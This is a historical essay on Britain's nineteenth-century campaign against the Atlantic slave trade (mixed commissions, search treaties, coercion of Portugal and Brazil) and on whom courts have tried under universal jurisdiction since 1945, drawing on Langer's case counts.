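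Napoleon unintentionally did more when he returned from exile in March 1815 and banned the French slave trade, apparently to win British support. He was defeated at Waterloo, but the restored king, Louis XVIII, then issued a ban of his own. British officials in Sierra Leone warned Castlereagh that such bans would achieve little unless navies could search foreign ships. They thought other countries would object less if a specially appointed tribunal, rather than a British court, judged the ships that Britain seized.

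### How the mixed commissions worked

Between July 1817 and May 1818 Britain signed treaties with Portugal, Spain and the Netherlands. Each treaty let the two navies search each other's merchant ships for slaves, seize ships carrying them illegally and bring those ships before a mixed commission. In return, Britain promised Spain £400,000, and it promised Portugal £300,000 and the cancellation of what remained of a £600,000 loan. Spain agreed to ban its trade everywhere from 1820, while Portugal kept the right to trade south of the equator.

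The first commissions sat in Sierra Leone, Havana, Rio de Janeiro and Suriname. Suppose a British warship stopped a Spanish schooner off West Africa in 1825 and found two hundred people in the hold. The case would have gone like this:

1. The captain put some of his own sailors aboard to take the schooner to Freetown, in Sierra Leone. Some of the captives almost always died before the case was over.
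2. The commission's registrar took the ship's papers and put a standard list of questions to witnesses from both ships.
3. A British judge and a Spanish judge read the evidence and heard an agent for each side. If they disagreed, they drew lots between a British and a Spanish arbitrator, who cast the deciding vote. Nobody could appeal.
4. If the judges condemned the schooner, the commission auctioned her and gave the captives certificates of freedom. The two governments split the proceeds, and the captors usually received prize money.
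5. If the judges found the seizure unlawful, the schooner sailed on with the captives still aboard. The judges could also order the captor to compensate the owner.

The treaties allowed twenty days for all this, but cases took anything from a few days to several months.

Drawing lots for the arbitrator stopped either country from controlling the result, as long as both sent judges. Brazil joined the system in 1826, after it became independent of Portugal. The British-Brazilian commission in Sierra Leone decided 109 cases, but a Brazilian judge took part in only 28. The British and Brazilian judges agreed in 18 of those. In the other ten, the arbitrator always sided with the judge from his own country, so the draw effectively decided the case. British judges decided the remaining 81 cases alone. Tropical disease killed many officials, and Britain replaced those it lost much faster than other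 governments did.

Martinez counted the outcomes in the Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade Database, now part of the SlaveVoyages project, which covers almost 35,000 slaving voyages:

| Seat of the commission | Ships condemned | Ships released | Share released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 484 | 29 | 6% |
| Havana | 48 | 7 | 13% |
| Rio de Janeiro | 25 | 14 | 36% |
| Luanda | 5 | 6 | 55% |
| Cape Town | 5 | 0 | 0% |

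The Royal Navy hunted for slave ships mostly off the coast of Sierra Leone, a British colony whose governor supported the commissions. The public was hostile in Rio and Havana, and someone in Rio threatened to murder the agent who argued the captors' cases. The Portuguese judges at Luanda in 1844 and 1845 were notorious for trading in slaves themselves, but the Luanda court heard too few cases for its percentage to mean much.

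The commissions freed nearly 80,000 people, about 65,000 of them in Sierra Leone. Those in Sierra Leone could live as free labourers as long as they stayed near the colony and slave traders did not recapture them. In Cuba and Brazil, the authorities hired freed Africans out as apprentices and kept renewing the apprenticeships, so most of them remained slaves in practice. One woman freed by the Havana commission ended up on a sugar plantation. When she hid her daughter to stop the family she worked for from selling the girl, the authorities imprisoned her. The British consul eventually got certificates of freedom for both.

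A captive's freedom also depended on where the navy had found the ship. The *Maria da Gloria* was carrying more than four hundred Africans when a British warship caught it. The commission in Rio refused the case because it considered the ship Portuguese, so a British crew sailed it back across the Atlantic to Sierra Leone. In 1834 the judges there found that the navy had seized the ship south of the equator, where Portugal had kept its right to trade in slaves. They released the ship, and it set off across the ocean again with the captives aboard. *International Criminal Law and Legal Memories of Abolition*, which examines this case and three others, points out that the commissions could free captives only if the search and seizure had been lawful, and not on the basis of their rights as human beings.

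The judges deserve some credit for their impartiality in this case. Portugal had not filled its seats on the court, so two British officials decided the case alone. They ruled against their own navy, although they wrote to London that the result distressed them. Navies and the states whose ships came before such a court had reason to trust it, but the four hundred people on board did not.

The commissions tried ships but had no power to punish the crews, who usually went free in port. In 1841 the judges in Sierra Leone complained that these sailors were joining the crews of other slave ships. Later treaties let the commissions hold a crew until its own government could try it, but national courts often acquitted slave traders. These treaties may also have encouraged captains to sail without a flag, since no country would then claim them for trial.

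### Condemning empty slavers

The first treaties let a commission condemn a ship only if it had captives aboard when the navy caught it. A slave ship on its way to Africa could therefore carry shackles for three hundred people past a British warship without risk of being condemned. In 1822 and 1823, Britain persuaded Spain and Portugal to extend the treaties to ships that had carried captives earlier on the same voyage, but ships that had not yet taken captives aboard were still exempt.

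An "equipment clause" closed this gap by letting courts condemn a ship for its fittings alone. Judges looked for manacles, planks for laying a slave deck, or far more food and water than the crew could need. The Dutch accepted such a clause readily, though few slavers used their flag by then. Spain resisted until 1835. After it signed, the traffic under the Spanish flag fell, and the traffic under the Portuguese flag, which no such clause covered, rose sharply. The overall trade was growing in those years, so the change in the law may not explain all of that rise.

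Brazil had agreed by treaty to joint courts with Britain in Rio and Sierra Leone, but its legislature refused to accept an equipment clause, which would have let the courts condemn ships fitted out for the slave trade even when they carried no slaves. In 1839 the British judges began condemning such ships anyway, by reinterpreting the existing treaty. The Brazilian judges objected, and Martinez thinks they probably had the better legal argument. When the judges disagreed, an arbitrator was chosen by lot, and many of the condemnations depended on a British arbitrator being drawn.

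The commissions condemned at least 225 ships with no captives aboard. At an average of about four hundred people a ship, these ships could have carried 90,000 people. That is an upper limit on how many people the seizures kept from being transported, because traders could load some of the same people onto other ships.

### Attempts to make slave trading piracy

Britain could have avoided most of this bargaining if other states had agreed to treat the slave trade as piracy. At the Congress of Aix-la-Chapelle in 1818, Russia proposed a neutral international body with its own council, courts and warships, which could search ships of every nation. British ministers doubted that anyone could run such a complicated system and thought treating slavers as pirates might be more practical.

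Britain never secured a general agreement to treat the slave trade as piracy. It proposed the idea at the Congress of Verona in 1822, but the powers only issued another declaration of principle. The Anglo-American treaty of 1824 failed after the US Senate amended it. In 1841 Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia signed a treaty in London that equated the trade with piracy, but France never ratified it. As *Hostes humani generis* recounts, Britain tried twice more while states were drafting the 1926 Slavery Convention. By then it was willing to accept just a right to visit and search ships, but the other delegations refused.

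In 1820 the United States made slave trading piracy under its own law, punishable by death. American prosecutors brought cases against more than a hundred people between 1837 and 1862 and won few of them. The government executed only one slave trader, Nathaniel Gordon, in New York in 1862.

### Why France and the United States refused searches

Under a mutual right of search, British officers would have done most of the searching. Americans had recent experience of British searches, because British warships had stopped American merchant ships before the War of 1812 and taken sailors off them to serve in the Royal Navy. In 1824 President James Monroe objected that peacetime searches for anything short of piracy were repugnant to the nation's feelings, and he thought mixed commissions were incompatible with the US Constitution.

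France was more willing for a while. In 1831 it agreed to mutual searches with Britain, on condition that each country's own courts tried its captured ships. French slavers then had to avoid two navies, and the French flag almost disappeared from the trade. But in 1841 French newspapers and the public turned against the searches for reasons that had little to do with slavery. They accused Britain of using abolition to control shipping. Britain had to agree to suspend the arrangement in 1845, and France promised to keep its own patrol off Africa.

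The suspicion that Britain was acting out of self-interest was partly unfair. Kaufmann and Pape argue that the campaign brought Britain no noticeable gain in wealth or power. Its new bases in West Africa were thousands of miles from the main trade routes, and its share of world sugar production fell from 55% in 1805 to 15% by 1850. But even a foreign government that believed Britain was sincere could object to a right to search for slaves, because it would have let British officers decide which merchant ships to delay, and a later British government might have used it less honestly.

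Slavers took advantage of the American refusal by sailing to Africa under the American flag, which kept British boarding parties away. They were usually safe from American warships on the way out too, because for many years American law did not cover slavers that had not yet taken captives aboard. Once the captives were aboard, the captain switched to another flag, because he could face the death penalty under the American one. Some ships carried two or more sets of papers for this purpose.

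In 1840 William Tucker of the Royal Navy and John Paine of the US Navy agreed off West Africa that each side would detain slavers covered by the other's laws and hand them over. Their governments had not authorised a treaty, and the US government disavowed the deal in 1841. After months of angry letters from American diplomats, the British government ordered its captains not to capture American ships or even visit them, "whether they shall have slaves on board or not". The captains could still board a ship to check its papers if they suspected that its American flag was false. In 1842 the United States promised to keep its own squadron off Africa, but it still refused to allow searches. The US Navy captured 103 slavers between 1837 and 1862, most of them after this promise.

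People at the time disagreed about how much the American refusal mattered. Lord Palmerston, foreign secretary for much of the period, told Parliament that the trade would be practically extinct if Spain and Brazil honestly kept their promises, whatever the Americans did. Commodore Charles Hotham, a former commander of the African patrol, thought the refusal was a more serious problem. The surviving records support Palmerston for the 1830s and 1840s, when few known slaving voyages were American, though a ship that changed flags halfway may be recorded only under the second. In the 1850s, when most other flags had become dangerous, ships with American flags or none at all dominated what was left of the trade, as the refuge argument predicts.

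### Acting without consent

By the late 1830s Portugal was the main refuge for slave traders. It would not accept an equipment clause, and talks on a new treaty had failed. Palmerston argued that Britain could legally act without a new treaty. The 1817 treaty let Portuguese ships carry slaves only between Portuguese possessions south of the equator. Palmerston reasoned that since Brazil was now independent, Portugal had no American colony left to supply, so its whole transatlantic slave trade broke the treaty.

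An 1839 Act of Parliament, often called Palmerston's Act, let British warships seize Portuguese slavers and British courts condemn them without a Portuguese judge. The House of Lords rejected the first version after the Duke of Wellington and others warned that it could lead to war. But Palmerston wrote privately that if Portugal declared war, "so much the better", because Britain would like to have several Portuguese colonies. His letter is the best evidence for what France and the United States suspected, although Portugal's refusal to keep its promises had provoked him.

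Portugal called the Act a gross usurpation of power but did not fight. After years of negotiation had failed to win its consent, it signed a treaty under coercion in 1842 that contained an equipment clause and set up more mixed commissions. Portuguese warships began catching slavers, and Portuguese prosecutors brought some of the crews to trial. The new commissions had little to do, because slavers stopped using the Portuguese flag.

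Brazil's agreement to the mixed commissions ran out in March 1845, and Brazil refused to renew it. Britain turned to another promise in the 1826 treaty, under which Brazil had agreed to regard slave trading by its subjects as piracy. British lawyers argued that the ordinary law of piracy therefore applied, so any state could seize the ships. In August Parliament passed Aberdeen's Act, which let British courts condemn Brazilian slave ships. The argument was doubtful, because two countries can agree to call something piracy without meaning to give each other's navies the powers that go with real piracy, and Brazil had just declined to go on allowing searches.

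The 1845 Act led to many more seizures, but the trade to Brazil grew. In 1846 Parliament removed the import duties that had protected sugar from British colonies, so Britain bought more Brazilian sugar and planters wanted more slaves to grow it. Many members of Parliament lost patience with the naval patrols, but in March 1850 a motion to withdraw the ships and abandon the treaties failed by 232 votes to 154.

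A few months later, British warships entered Brazilian harbours and seized or burned slave ships at anchor. At Paranaguá, in the south, a British warship and a Brazilian fort fired on each other. Until then Britain had mostly relied on the power to seize ships at sea, but now it was using force inside another state's territory. No treaty allowed this, and neither of Britain's Acts could authorise it under international law.

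British officers had already used force on land in Africa, though at first they sought local consent. Being in charge of the *Maria da Gloria* as a young officer had made Joseph Denman a committed abolitionist. In 1840 he landed at Gallinas, near Sierra Leone, to rescue a kidnapped woman and her baby. He persuaded the local ruler to sign a treaty against the slave trade and joined the ruler's men in burning the Spanish traders' storehouses. The slave trade there collapsed. Parliament rewarded Denman and his crew with £4,000, and other captains copied him.

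Then Lord Aberdeen replaced Palmerston as foreign secretary and circulated legal advice that such raids were illegal. Slave traders heard about the advice and resumed trading. One of them sued Denman in London for £180,000, and the court did not rule in Denman's favour until 1848. The government's lawyers then decided that raids were lawful if a treaty with the local ruler allowed them. Several years of effective enforcement had been lost, though the government deserves credit that a slave trader could challenge a popular naval officer in its courts.

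Britain obtained consent to a treaty against the slave trade by replacing the king of Lagos, in what is now Nigeria. The king, Kosoko, had refused to sign. British forces attacked the town in November and December 1851, drove him out and restored his uncle Akitoye, a former king who had promised to ban the trade. Akitoye signed the treaty on 1 January 1852. Britain annexed Lagos in 1861.

### The end of the trade to Brazil and Cuba

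Brazil could not risk a war with its main trading partner. In September 1850, within three months of the harbour raids, it passed a new law against the slave trade and began to enforce it. About thirty thousand captives had arrived in Brazil in 1850. According to Martinez's figures, five thousand arrived in 1851 and none in 1853. In 1855 the crew of the *Mary E. Smith*, an American schooner with about four hundred captives aboard, could find nowhere to land them, and a Brazilian warship eventually caught the ship.

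Historians of Brazil have long argued over how much of this was Britain's doing. Brazil had domestic reasons to end the trade. Planters had bought so many Africans in the late 1840s that they could manage without more for a time, and many planters owed the slave traders money. Politicians feared revolts. Yellow fever broke out in Rio in the summer of 1849–50, and people blamed slave ships. The government had also recently put down a series of regional rebellions, which left it better able to enforce a law that powerful people disliked.

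These reasons help explain why the 1850 law worked when Brazil had ignored its own earlier ban for about twenty years. They explain the timing less well, since most of them had existed for years. The raids forced ministers to choose between stopping the slavers themselves and watching the British navy do it in Brazilian ports. Once ministers chose to act, Brazilian police succeeded on the beaches where British patrols had failed at sea, because a slaver could evade a few warships in the ocean but still had to land hundreds of people and sell them.

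The trade to Cuba lasted longer. A new Spanish governor closed Havana's open slave markets in the 1840s and imports fell, but they rose again in the mid-1850s, when sugar prices went up and officials relaxed enforcement. Britain did not dare to raid Cuban harbours because it was already quarrelling with the United States over ship searches and feared giving the Americans an excuse to annex the island. By 1860 the British navy was doing very little to stop the Cuban trade.

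The Civil War finally changed American policy. Abraham Lincoln's government wanted to keep Britain from helping the South, and it also considered the slave trade a moral issue. When British diplomats proposed a treaty in March 1862, the secretary of state, William Seward, asked only that it appear to be an American idea, and the British produced a false set of letters to help him. With the senators from the seceding states gone, the Senate approved the treaty unanimously in April. It allowed each country to search the other's ships and set up mixed commissions in New York, Sierra Leone and Cape Town. Slavers had stopped using the American flag, and the commissions never heard a case. Cuba's slave trade ended in 1867.

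Martinez concludes from the Brazilian case that American participation may not have been necessary to end the slave trade, and from the Cuban case that it was probably sufficient. The second conclusion is too strong, because the trade was already becoming less attractive when the treaty removed the last flag that protected slave ships. Sugar prices fell in the 1860s, Cuban officials enforced the law more seriously, and traders could see that slavery itself might be doomed.

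### Ships, lives and money

Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), which summarises recent archival work by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, reports that British patrols captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. But Kaufmann and Pape report that slavers shipped an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic in each decade from 1811 to 1850, or 2.1 million in all. Even if all 150,000 were freed in those four decades, that is one person for every fourteen shipped.

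The risk to shipowners was greater than that ratio suggests. From 1830 to 1845 an average of 19% of known slaving voyages ended before a mixed commission, and in 1835 the figure was 39%. These percentages are probably too high, because the database drew partly on court records and so is more likely to include ships that the navy caught. Even a real risk of one in five would not have ruined a profitable business. As a hypothetical example, if a voyage cost £10,000 and a successful one earned £20,000, five voyages would cost £50,000 and the four that got through would earn £80,000.

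The patrols made slaving more expensive. Slave prices rose, and some insurers stopped covering ships that the navy might seize. Captain Edward Butterfield, who seized forty vessels between 1840 and 1842, told Parliament that his seizures had kept one group of captives waiting on the coast for fourteen months. He also met traders who were going home to Rio because the business no longer paid. Other witnesses thought that the patrols made the voyage crueller, because slavers packed people in more tightly. Palmerston believed that the trade would have grown enormously without the patrols. He may have been right, but there is no way to test this directly.

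According to Gwee and Tan, the patrols were at best modestly successful, and Brazil's 1850 law had a much larger effect. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with eliminating about 80% of the trade. The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, because Kaufmann and Pape treat the decisions of Brazil and Cuba to enforce their bans as results of British coercion, while Gwee and Tan consider the patrols separately from changes in the countries that bought slaves. Gwee and Tan agree that the 1845 Act put pressure on Brazil.

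Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign cost Britain 1.78% of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867. Policing other countries' ships, including the navy, the diplomats and the courts, accounted for only 0.05% of national income. Most of the rest was business that Britain lost when it gave up its own slave trade and its sugar colonies declined, along with the higher price that its consumers paid for sugar. The total also includes the compensation that Parliament paid to slave owners in the 1830s. About 5,000 Britons died in the campaign, mostly of disease.

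Suppressing the slave trade took a large part of the Royal Navy. Gwee and Tan find that just over 14% of the fleet was on anti-slavery patrol at the peak, around 1850. Martinez cites an older estimate of between a sixth and a quarter for the 1840s. Few countries today would assign that much of their fleet to a cause that gained them nothing. Gwee and Tan also studied the votes in Parliament on whether to end the patrols and found that members who supported the patrols did so mainly out of moral conviction. Kaufmann and Pape add that religious reformers often held the balance between the main parties, so governments found it safer to continue the campaign than to drop it.

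The two main studies disagree about whether consent or force ended the trade. Kaufmann and Pape think that the law mostly got in the way, since a slaver could escape by changing flags until Britain had a search treaty with every maritime state. Martinez thinks that law and force were both necessary. The history fits her view better, though Britain could coerce only some states. Portugal and Brazil gave in because they were weak, and Britain could claim to be holding them to promises they had already made. It could not do the same to France or the United States. Britain lost a search treaty in its quarrel with France, and the United States remained a gap in the treaty system until Washington had its own reasons to close it. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* concludes from the campaign that liberal states should use force sparingly and rethink the alternatives, but warns that those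 are unlikely to be easy either.

### Anti-slavery as a reason for colonial rule

The campaign gave European governments a respectable reason to intervene in Africa. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021), a history of humanitarian intervention, argues that the fight against the slave trade created a new idea of intervention, in which states used military force to enforce an agreed humanitarian rule. Abolition then became a guiding aim of what Europeans called their civilising mission. By 1848 Britain had about forty anti-slavery treaties with African rulers. Some of those rulers wanted the treaties, but a ruler who refused could lose his throne, as happened in Lagos.

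By the 1880s the Atlantic trade was over, but traders were still taking captives from East and Central Africa to the Muslim world. At the Berlin conference of 1884–85, the powers with territory or influence in the Congo basin promised to use every means they had to end the trade there. The Brussels Act of 1890 turned such promises into a long treaty. It regulated the routes that slave caravans used, allowed some searches at sea, freed any slave who took refuge on a member's ship, and set up an office in Zanzibar to exchange information.

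However, the first remedy the Act listed was for the colonial powers to extend their government and armed forces in Africa, with forts, roads and railways into the interior. A government that wanted more territory could therefore present its conquests as carrying out the treaty. Zanzibar signed the Act, but the rulers of the interior, where the forts would stand, had no say. *Hostes humani generis* acknowledges the Act's humanitarian provisions but adds that the Act served the powers' territorial and commercial ambitions.

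Leopold II of Belgium, who ruled the Congo Free State as his personal possession, gained a good deal from the conference. It let him charge import duties there, which the Berlin agreement had forbidden, partly on the ground that fighting slavers was expensive. In the following years, his officials and the companies he licensed forced Congolese villagers to collect rubber, taking hostages and killing people who did not bring enough.

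States continued to disagree about searches at sea. The Brussels Act limited searches to ships under 500 tons, within a zone around the Red Sea, the Persian Gulf and the western Indian Ocean. France ratified the Act but refused to accept the articles on searches. After the First World War the colonial powers abandoned the Act because they disliked its restrictions on commerce. In 1919 they replaced it with a promise to "endeavour" to suppress slavery and the slave trade.

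## Whom courts have tried under universal jurisdiction since 1945

Universal jurisdiction gives every state the same power, so Senegal may try an American for torture on the same terms as Spain may try a Senegalese. Critics say that courts use this power only against people from weak states. Genocide, torture, war crimes and crimes against humanity are a better test of that claim than piracy, because officials commit many of these crimes and their governments often want to protect them, while governments seldom defend pirates.

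For decades after 1945, states rarely tried international crimes to which they had no link. The Allies did not need universal jurisdiction to try Germany's leaders at Nuremberg, because they governed Germany at the time. *The Diplomacy of Universal Jurisdiction* (Langer 2011) recounts that a few states wrote universal jurisdiction into their laws after the war. Apart from Israel's trial of Eichmann, states made little use of it until the Cold War ended.

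### Pinochet in London

Augusto Pinochet flew to London in September 1998 for back surgery. Baltasar Garzón, a Spanish judge already investigating killings under the former military governments of Chile and Argentina, issued a warrant that October, and British police arrested Pinochet. The first charges concerned murdered Spaniards, but Garzón later widened the extradition request to cover victims with no tie to Spain.

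Pinochet claimed the immunity of a former head of state. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled three times, partly because one judge in the first hearing had links to Amnesty International, which had argued in the case. In March 1999 it held that Britain could extradite him, but only for torture committed after 8 December 1988, when Britain's membership of the torture convention took effect. Chile and Spain had also joined the convention, which covers torture by officials, and almost nobody could have been punished under it if official acts were immune. The cut-off date removed most of the case because Pinochet's government had committed its worst crimes in the 1970s.

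By then the Chilean, Spanish and British governments wanted the case against Pinochet to end. Chile's centre-left coalition feared that it would lose the next election because of the arrest, and it promised that Chilean courts could try him. According to journalists whom Langer cites, the three governments agreed in the summer of 1999 to release him on humanitarian grounds. Doctors appointed by Britain found him unfit for trial, and Straw let him go in March 2000.

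### Belgium and the Arrest Warrant case

Belgium had gone further than Spain. In 1993 its parliament unanimously gave Belgian courts jurisdiction over war crimes committed by anyone, anywhere. The 1994 genocide in Rwanda, a former Belgian colony, increased support for the law, and in 1999 parliament added genocide and crimes against humanity and abolished immunity for officials. Belgian procedure made the law unusually powerful because victims could take a complaint straight to an investigating judge, who had life tenure, and so start a case that the government did not want.

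In the first trial, in 2001, a Brussels jury convicted four Rwandans of war crimes, and they received sentences of twelve to twenty years. Rwanda's government had let Belgian investigators into the country. But people also filed complaints against leaders whose governments objected, including Ariel Sharon of Israel, Fidel Castro of Cuba and Rwanda's own president, Paul Kagame.

One complaint, against Abdulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, led to a case at the International Court of Justice. *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Van den Wyngaert* recounts that victims who had fled to Belgium accused him of giving speeches in 1998, before he became a minister, that incited people to attack Tutsi residents of Kinshasa. Manhunts and lynchings allegedly followed. In April 2000 a Belgian judge issued a warrant for his arrest and circulated it through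 Interpol, and Congo sued Belgium.

In *Arrest Warrant of 11 April 2000* (2002), the International Court of Justice held by thirteen votes to three that a serving foreign minister is immune from the criminal courts of other states, and that Belgium had broken the law merely by issuing and circulating the warrant. It ordered Belgium, by ten votes to six, to cancel the warrant. The immunity protects the office more than the person. A minister's own state can still try him or waive his immunity, and once he leaves office, foreign courts can try him for acts committed before he took office. Abdoulaye Yerodia, the Congolese minister named in the warrant, had left the government by the time of the judgment.

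The court did not decide whether Belgium had jurisdiction in the first place. Congo had challenged universal jurisdiction in its application but dropped the point from its final submissions, so the court assumed for the sake of argument that Belgium had it. Several judges gave their own views, and they disagreed sharply:

- Guillaume (2002), the court's president, wrote in his *Separate opinion* that the Belgian judge had no jurisdiction. Besides piracy, he accepted it only where a treaty covers suspects found on a state's territory.
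- Christine Van den Wyngaert, the judge Belgium had appointed for the case, thought the law clearly permits universal jurisdiction over war crimes and crimes against humanity, even when the accused is abroad.
- Higgins, Kooijmans and Buergenthal (2002), in their *Joint Separate Opinion*, took a middle position. They found almost no national law or case that did without some link to the prosecuting state, but they did not think that this made such a case unlawful.

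The African Union later complained that the court had avoided the question. But the ruling on immunity protected the most senior leaders while they held office, and might have been expected to end the worst of Belgium's diplomatic trouble.

### How Belgium and Spain cut back their laws

In February 2003 Belgium's highest court confirmed that Israeli prime minister Ariel Sharon was immune while in office. Generals and former leaders have no such protection, and the court also held that a case could begin even if the accused was not in Belgium. Israel withdrew its ambassador. In March seven Iraqis filed a complaint against former president George H. W. Bush, Dick Cheney, Colin Powell and General Norman Schwarzkopf over the 1991 bombing of Baghdad shelters, which had killed 403 people.

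Powell, by then secretary of state, told Belgium that it was endangering its position as host of NATO's headquarters. In April parliament allowed the government to pass such cases to the accused's own country. Three weeks later, alleged victims of the new Iraq war filed a complaint against General Tommy Franks, who had commanded the invasion. In June Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, said that Belgium "appears not to respect the sovereignty of other countries" and announced that the United States would not pay for a new NATO building while the law remained in force.

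Belgium's parliament repealed its universal jurisdiction law in August 2003. Under the new rules, Belgium could use universal jurisdiction only against people who had since become Belgian citizens or residents, and only the federal prosecutor could start a case. The cases against Bush, Sharon, Castro and Kagame ended the next month. Belgian juries convicted two more Rwandans in 2005 and another in 2007.

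Spain's 1985 law allowed any Spanish citizen to bring a prosecution, even without being a victim. It led to only one trial, that of Adolfo Scilingo, a retired Argentine naval captain. He had told a journalist that the navy killed some two thousand prisoners by throwing them unconscious from aircraft, and he came to Spain in 1997 for a television interview. Argentina at first refused to help the Spanish judge Baltasar Garzón, but had changed its policy by the time of the trial in 2005.

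In September 2005, Spain's Constitutional Court ruled that a universal jurisdiction case needed no link to Spain. Complaints followed against Chinese leaders over Tibet, Israeli officials over a bomb dropped on Gaza, and American officials over Guantánamo. In May 2009 the Chinese embassy demanded "immediate and effective measures" to end one of the Tibet cases. Within weeks the two main parties agreed to require that the accused be in Spain, that some victims be Spanish, or that the case have some other relevant link to Spain. The lower house approved the change by 329 votes to 9.

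One Tibet case survived because a complainant was a Spanish citizen, and in early 2014 a Spanish judge ordered the arrest of China's former president Jiang Zemin. Parliament narrowed the law again that year, and having a Spanish victim was no longer enough to bring a case for genocide or crimes against humanity. Ethics & International Affairs (2017) reports that Spain had dropped several cases against Chinese officials by 2015 after persistent pressure from China.

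### Who reached trial

Langer tried to find every criminal complaint made worldwide under universal jurisdiction for genocide, torture, war crimes or crimes against humanity from 1961 to mid-2010. He counted each accused person separately and included cases that the authorities started themselves. He found 1,051, of which only 32 had led to a trial.

| Accused | Complaints | Tried |
|---|---|---|
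| Nazi suspects of any nationality | 359 | 5 |
| Former Yugoslavs | 185 | 8 |
| Argentines | 121 | 1 |
| Rwandans | 87 | 11 |
| Americans | 55 | 0 |
| Chinese | 44 | 0 |
| Israelis | 44 | 0 |
| Afghans | 4 | 4 |
| All others | 152 | 3 |

None of the 143 complaints against Americans, Chinese and Israelis led to a trial, though about four would have at the average rate. Three-quarters of the people tried were Nazi suspects, former Yugoslavs or Rwandans, whose governments did not defend them. The home states of the four Afghans and one Congolese man who were tried did not protest either. Tunisia and Mauritania each protested when France tried one of their citizens, but France convicted both men in their absence and neither served any time.

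Langer explains this pattern by what a government stands to gain or lose from a trial. Trying a foreign torturer pleases human rights groups and some voters, but the gain is small because most voters care more about their own jobs and safety, and a government can show concern more easily by granting the victims asylum. The possible loss depends on how the accused's country can retaliate. Rwanda could do little to Belgium even if it wanted to, while the United States could threaten to move NATO's headquarters. As the accused's government becomes more powerful, the possible loss soon exceeds any likely gain.

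The same reasoning explains why France had fewer public quarrels than Belgium and Spain. French prosecutors, who answer to the government, could stop many unwelcome cases early. When campaigners filed a torture complaint against Rumsfeld during his visit to France in 2007, the Paris prosecutor dismissed it after the foreign ministry advised that he was immune even after leaving office. Belgian and Spanish judges could proceed without the government's approval, so politicians there had to change the law to stop them.

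Langer considers three other explanations. Prosecutors might have chosen the cases with the strongest evidence, but the Nazi trials of the 1980s and 1990s relied on memories of events from forty years earlier. They might have stepped in where nobody else was prosecuting, but Rwanda and Yugoslavia already had international tribunals. Or they might have tried whoever was within reach, but many such suspects never faced trial. An Algerian former defence minister, for example, left France in 2001 before police could question him, allegedly with help from French officials.

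Langer probably gives too little weight to the third explanation, migration. Most of those who stood trial had settled in the country that tried them. Rwandan killers fled to Belgium after losing a war, while Chinese ministers had no need to flee. Migration therefore accounts for some of the difference between the nationalities, but 32 trials are too few to show how much. It cannot explain why Belgium and Spain changed their laws.

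### Refugees and the rise in trials

*The Quiet Expansion of Universal Jurisdiction* (Langer and Eason, 2019) extended the count to the end of 2017 and found that completed trials had increased, from eight in the decade to 1997 to 18 in the next decade and 34 in the decade to 2017. Many scholars had written that universal jurisdiction was dying because Belgium and Spain had cut back their laws. The International Criminal Court finished seven trials for international crimes between 2008 and 2017, two of them without a verdict.

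Complaints also rose in the last decade, from 503 to 815. But the higher figure includes an estimated 300 suspects in one German investigation into Syria, and without them the number hardly changed. The growth in trials is better established because trials are public.

The main reason seems to be that suspects now arrive as refugees. About 65% of those tried had applied for asylum in the country that tried them. Germany asks asylum seekers whether they have witnessed war crimes, and several states have set up special police units for these cases. Some suspects are caught by chance. One Rwandan refugee recognised another, Etienne Nzabonimana, in a Brussels grocery shop, and a Belgian jury later convicted him. Governments would usually rather deport such people, but they cannot lawfully send anyone back to a war where he faces serious harm. They must then either try a suspected killer or let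 him live freely among his victims.

*Universal Jurisdiction Is Not Disappearing* (Langer 2015) describes the change as a move from seeing states as "global enforcers" to the more modest aim of denying safe haven. Germany's Syrian cases show both the value and the limits of that aim. Anwar Raslan, a colonel in Syrian intelligence, had overseen interrogations at a Damascus prison before he defected and obtained asylum in Germany. In January 2022 a court in Koblenz sentenced him to life imprisonment for crimes against humanity. In June 2025 a Frankfurt court gave the same sentence to Alaa Mousa, a Syrian doctor who had tortured prisoners in military hospitals and later practised medicine in Germany. German prosecutors also obtained a warrant for Jamil Hassan, the far more senior chief of air force intelligence, but could not arrest him.

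Some lawyers doubt that such trials count as universal jurisdiction, because the accused lives in the country that tries him. *The Enforcement of Universal Jurisdiction* (Sanders, 2021) finds that states have very rarely used the power without any link to the offender or the crime. Garrod argues that these trials, like those of Somali pirates, rest on treaties. Langer and Eason reply that only links that existed when the crime took place matter. They also point out that Spain convicted Scilingo of killing thirty people whom nobody had shown to be Spanish, and that its supreme court did not rely on a treaty.

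### The African Union's complaint

In July 2008 the African Union's leaders, meeting in Sharm el-Sheikh, condemned what they called the abuse of universal jurisdiction by European states. Kagame had complained of the Spanish indictments, and in 2006 a French judge had also issued warrants for nine Rwandan officials over the shooting down of their country's presidential plane. The French case did not depend on universal jurisdiction, because three of the dead were French, but African governments saw former colonial powers once again judging them. In 2009 the African Union asked its members to list every case pending outside Africa against "African personalities".

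The African Union and the European Union appointed six independent experts, three of them African, to examine the dispute. The Council of the European Union's *The AU-EU Expert Report on the Principle of Universal Jurisdiction* (2009) mostly supported the European side on the law. The experts found that states generally accept universal jurisdiction over genocide, torture, war crimes and crimes against humanity, and that a state using it has no duty to let the country where the crime happened prosecute first. They also listed many African states that claim the same power, including the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which had sued Belgium for using it and whose own law removed the immunity of foreign officials.

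This reply shows that the power is lawful, but not that Europeans used it evenly. Regrouping Langer's figures shows that Africans made up about 14% of the people named in complaints but 44% of those tried, so a complaint against an African was much more likely to lead to a trial. However, 11 of the 14 Africans tried were Rwandans, mostly accused of taking part in a genocide that Rwanda's government wanted punished. None of Kagame's officers had stood trial. The trials were therefore uneven, but they seldom brought a European court into conflict with an African government.

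Over the whole period from 1945 to 2017, Africans were still fewer than half of those tried. The rest were mainly Europeans and people from the Middle East. That does not fully answer the complaint either, because the Europeans were Nazi suspects and former Yugoslavs.

Some former colonies have also used universal jurisdiction. An Argentine judge opened an investigation into crimes under Spain's dictator Francisco Franco after relatives of victims filed a complaint in 2010, and issued warrants for more than twenty people. Spain, which had once sought the extradition of Argentine officers, refused to extradite anyone. In 2016 a special court in Senegal convicted Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, of crimes against humanity. The African Union had pressed Senegal to try him and helped to pay for the trial. This allowed the African Union to oppose European courts without defending impunity.

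### The International Criminal Court's choice of cases

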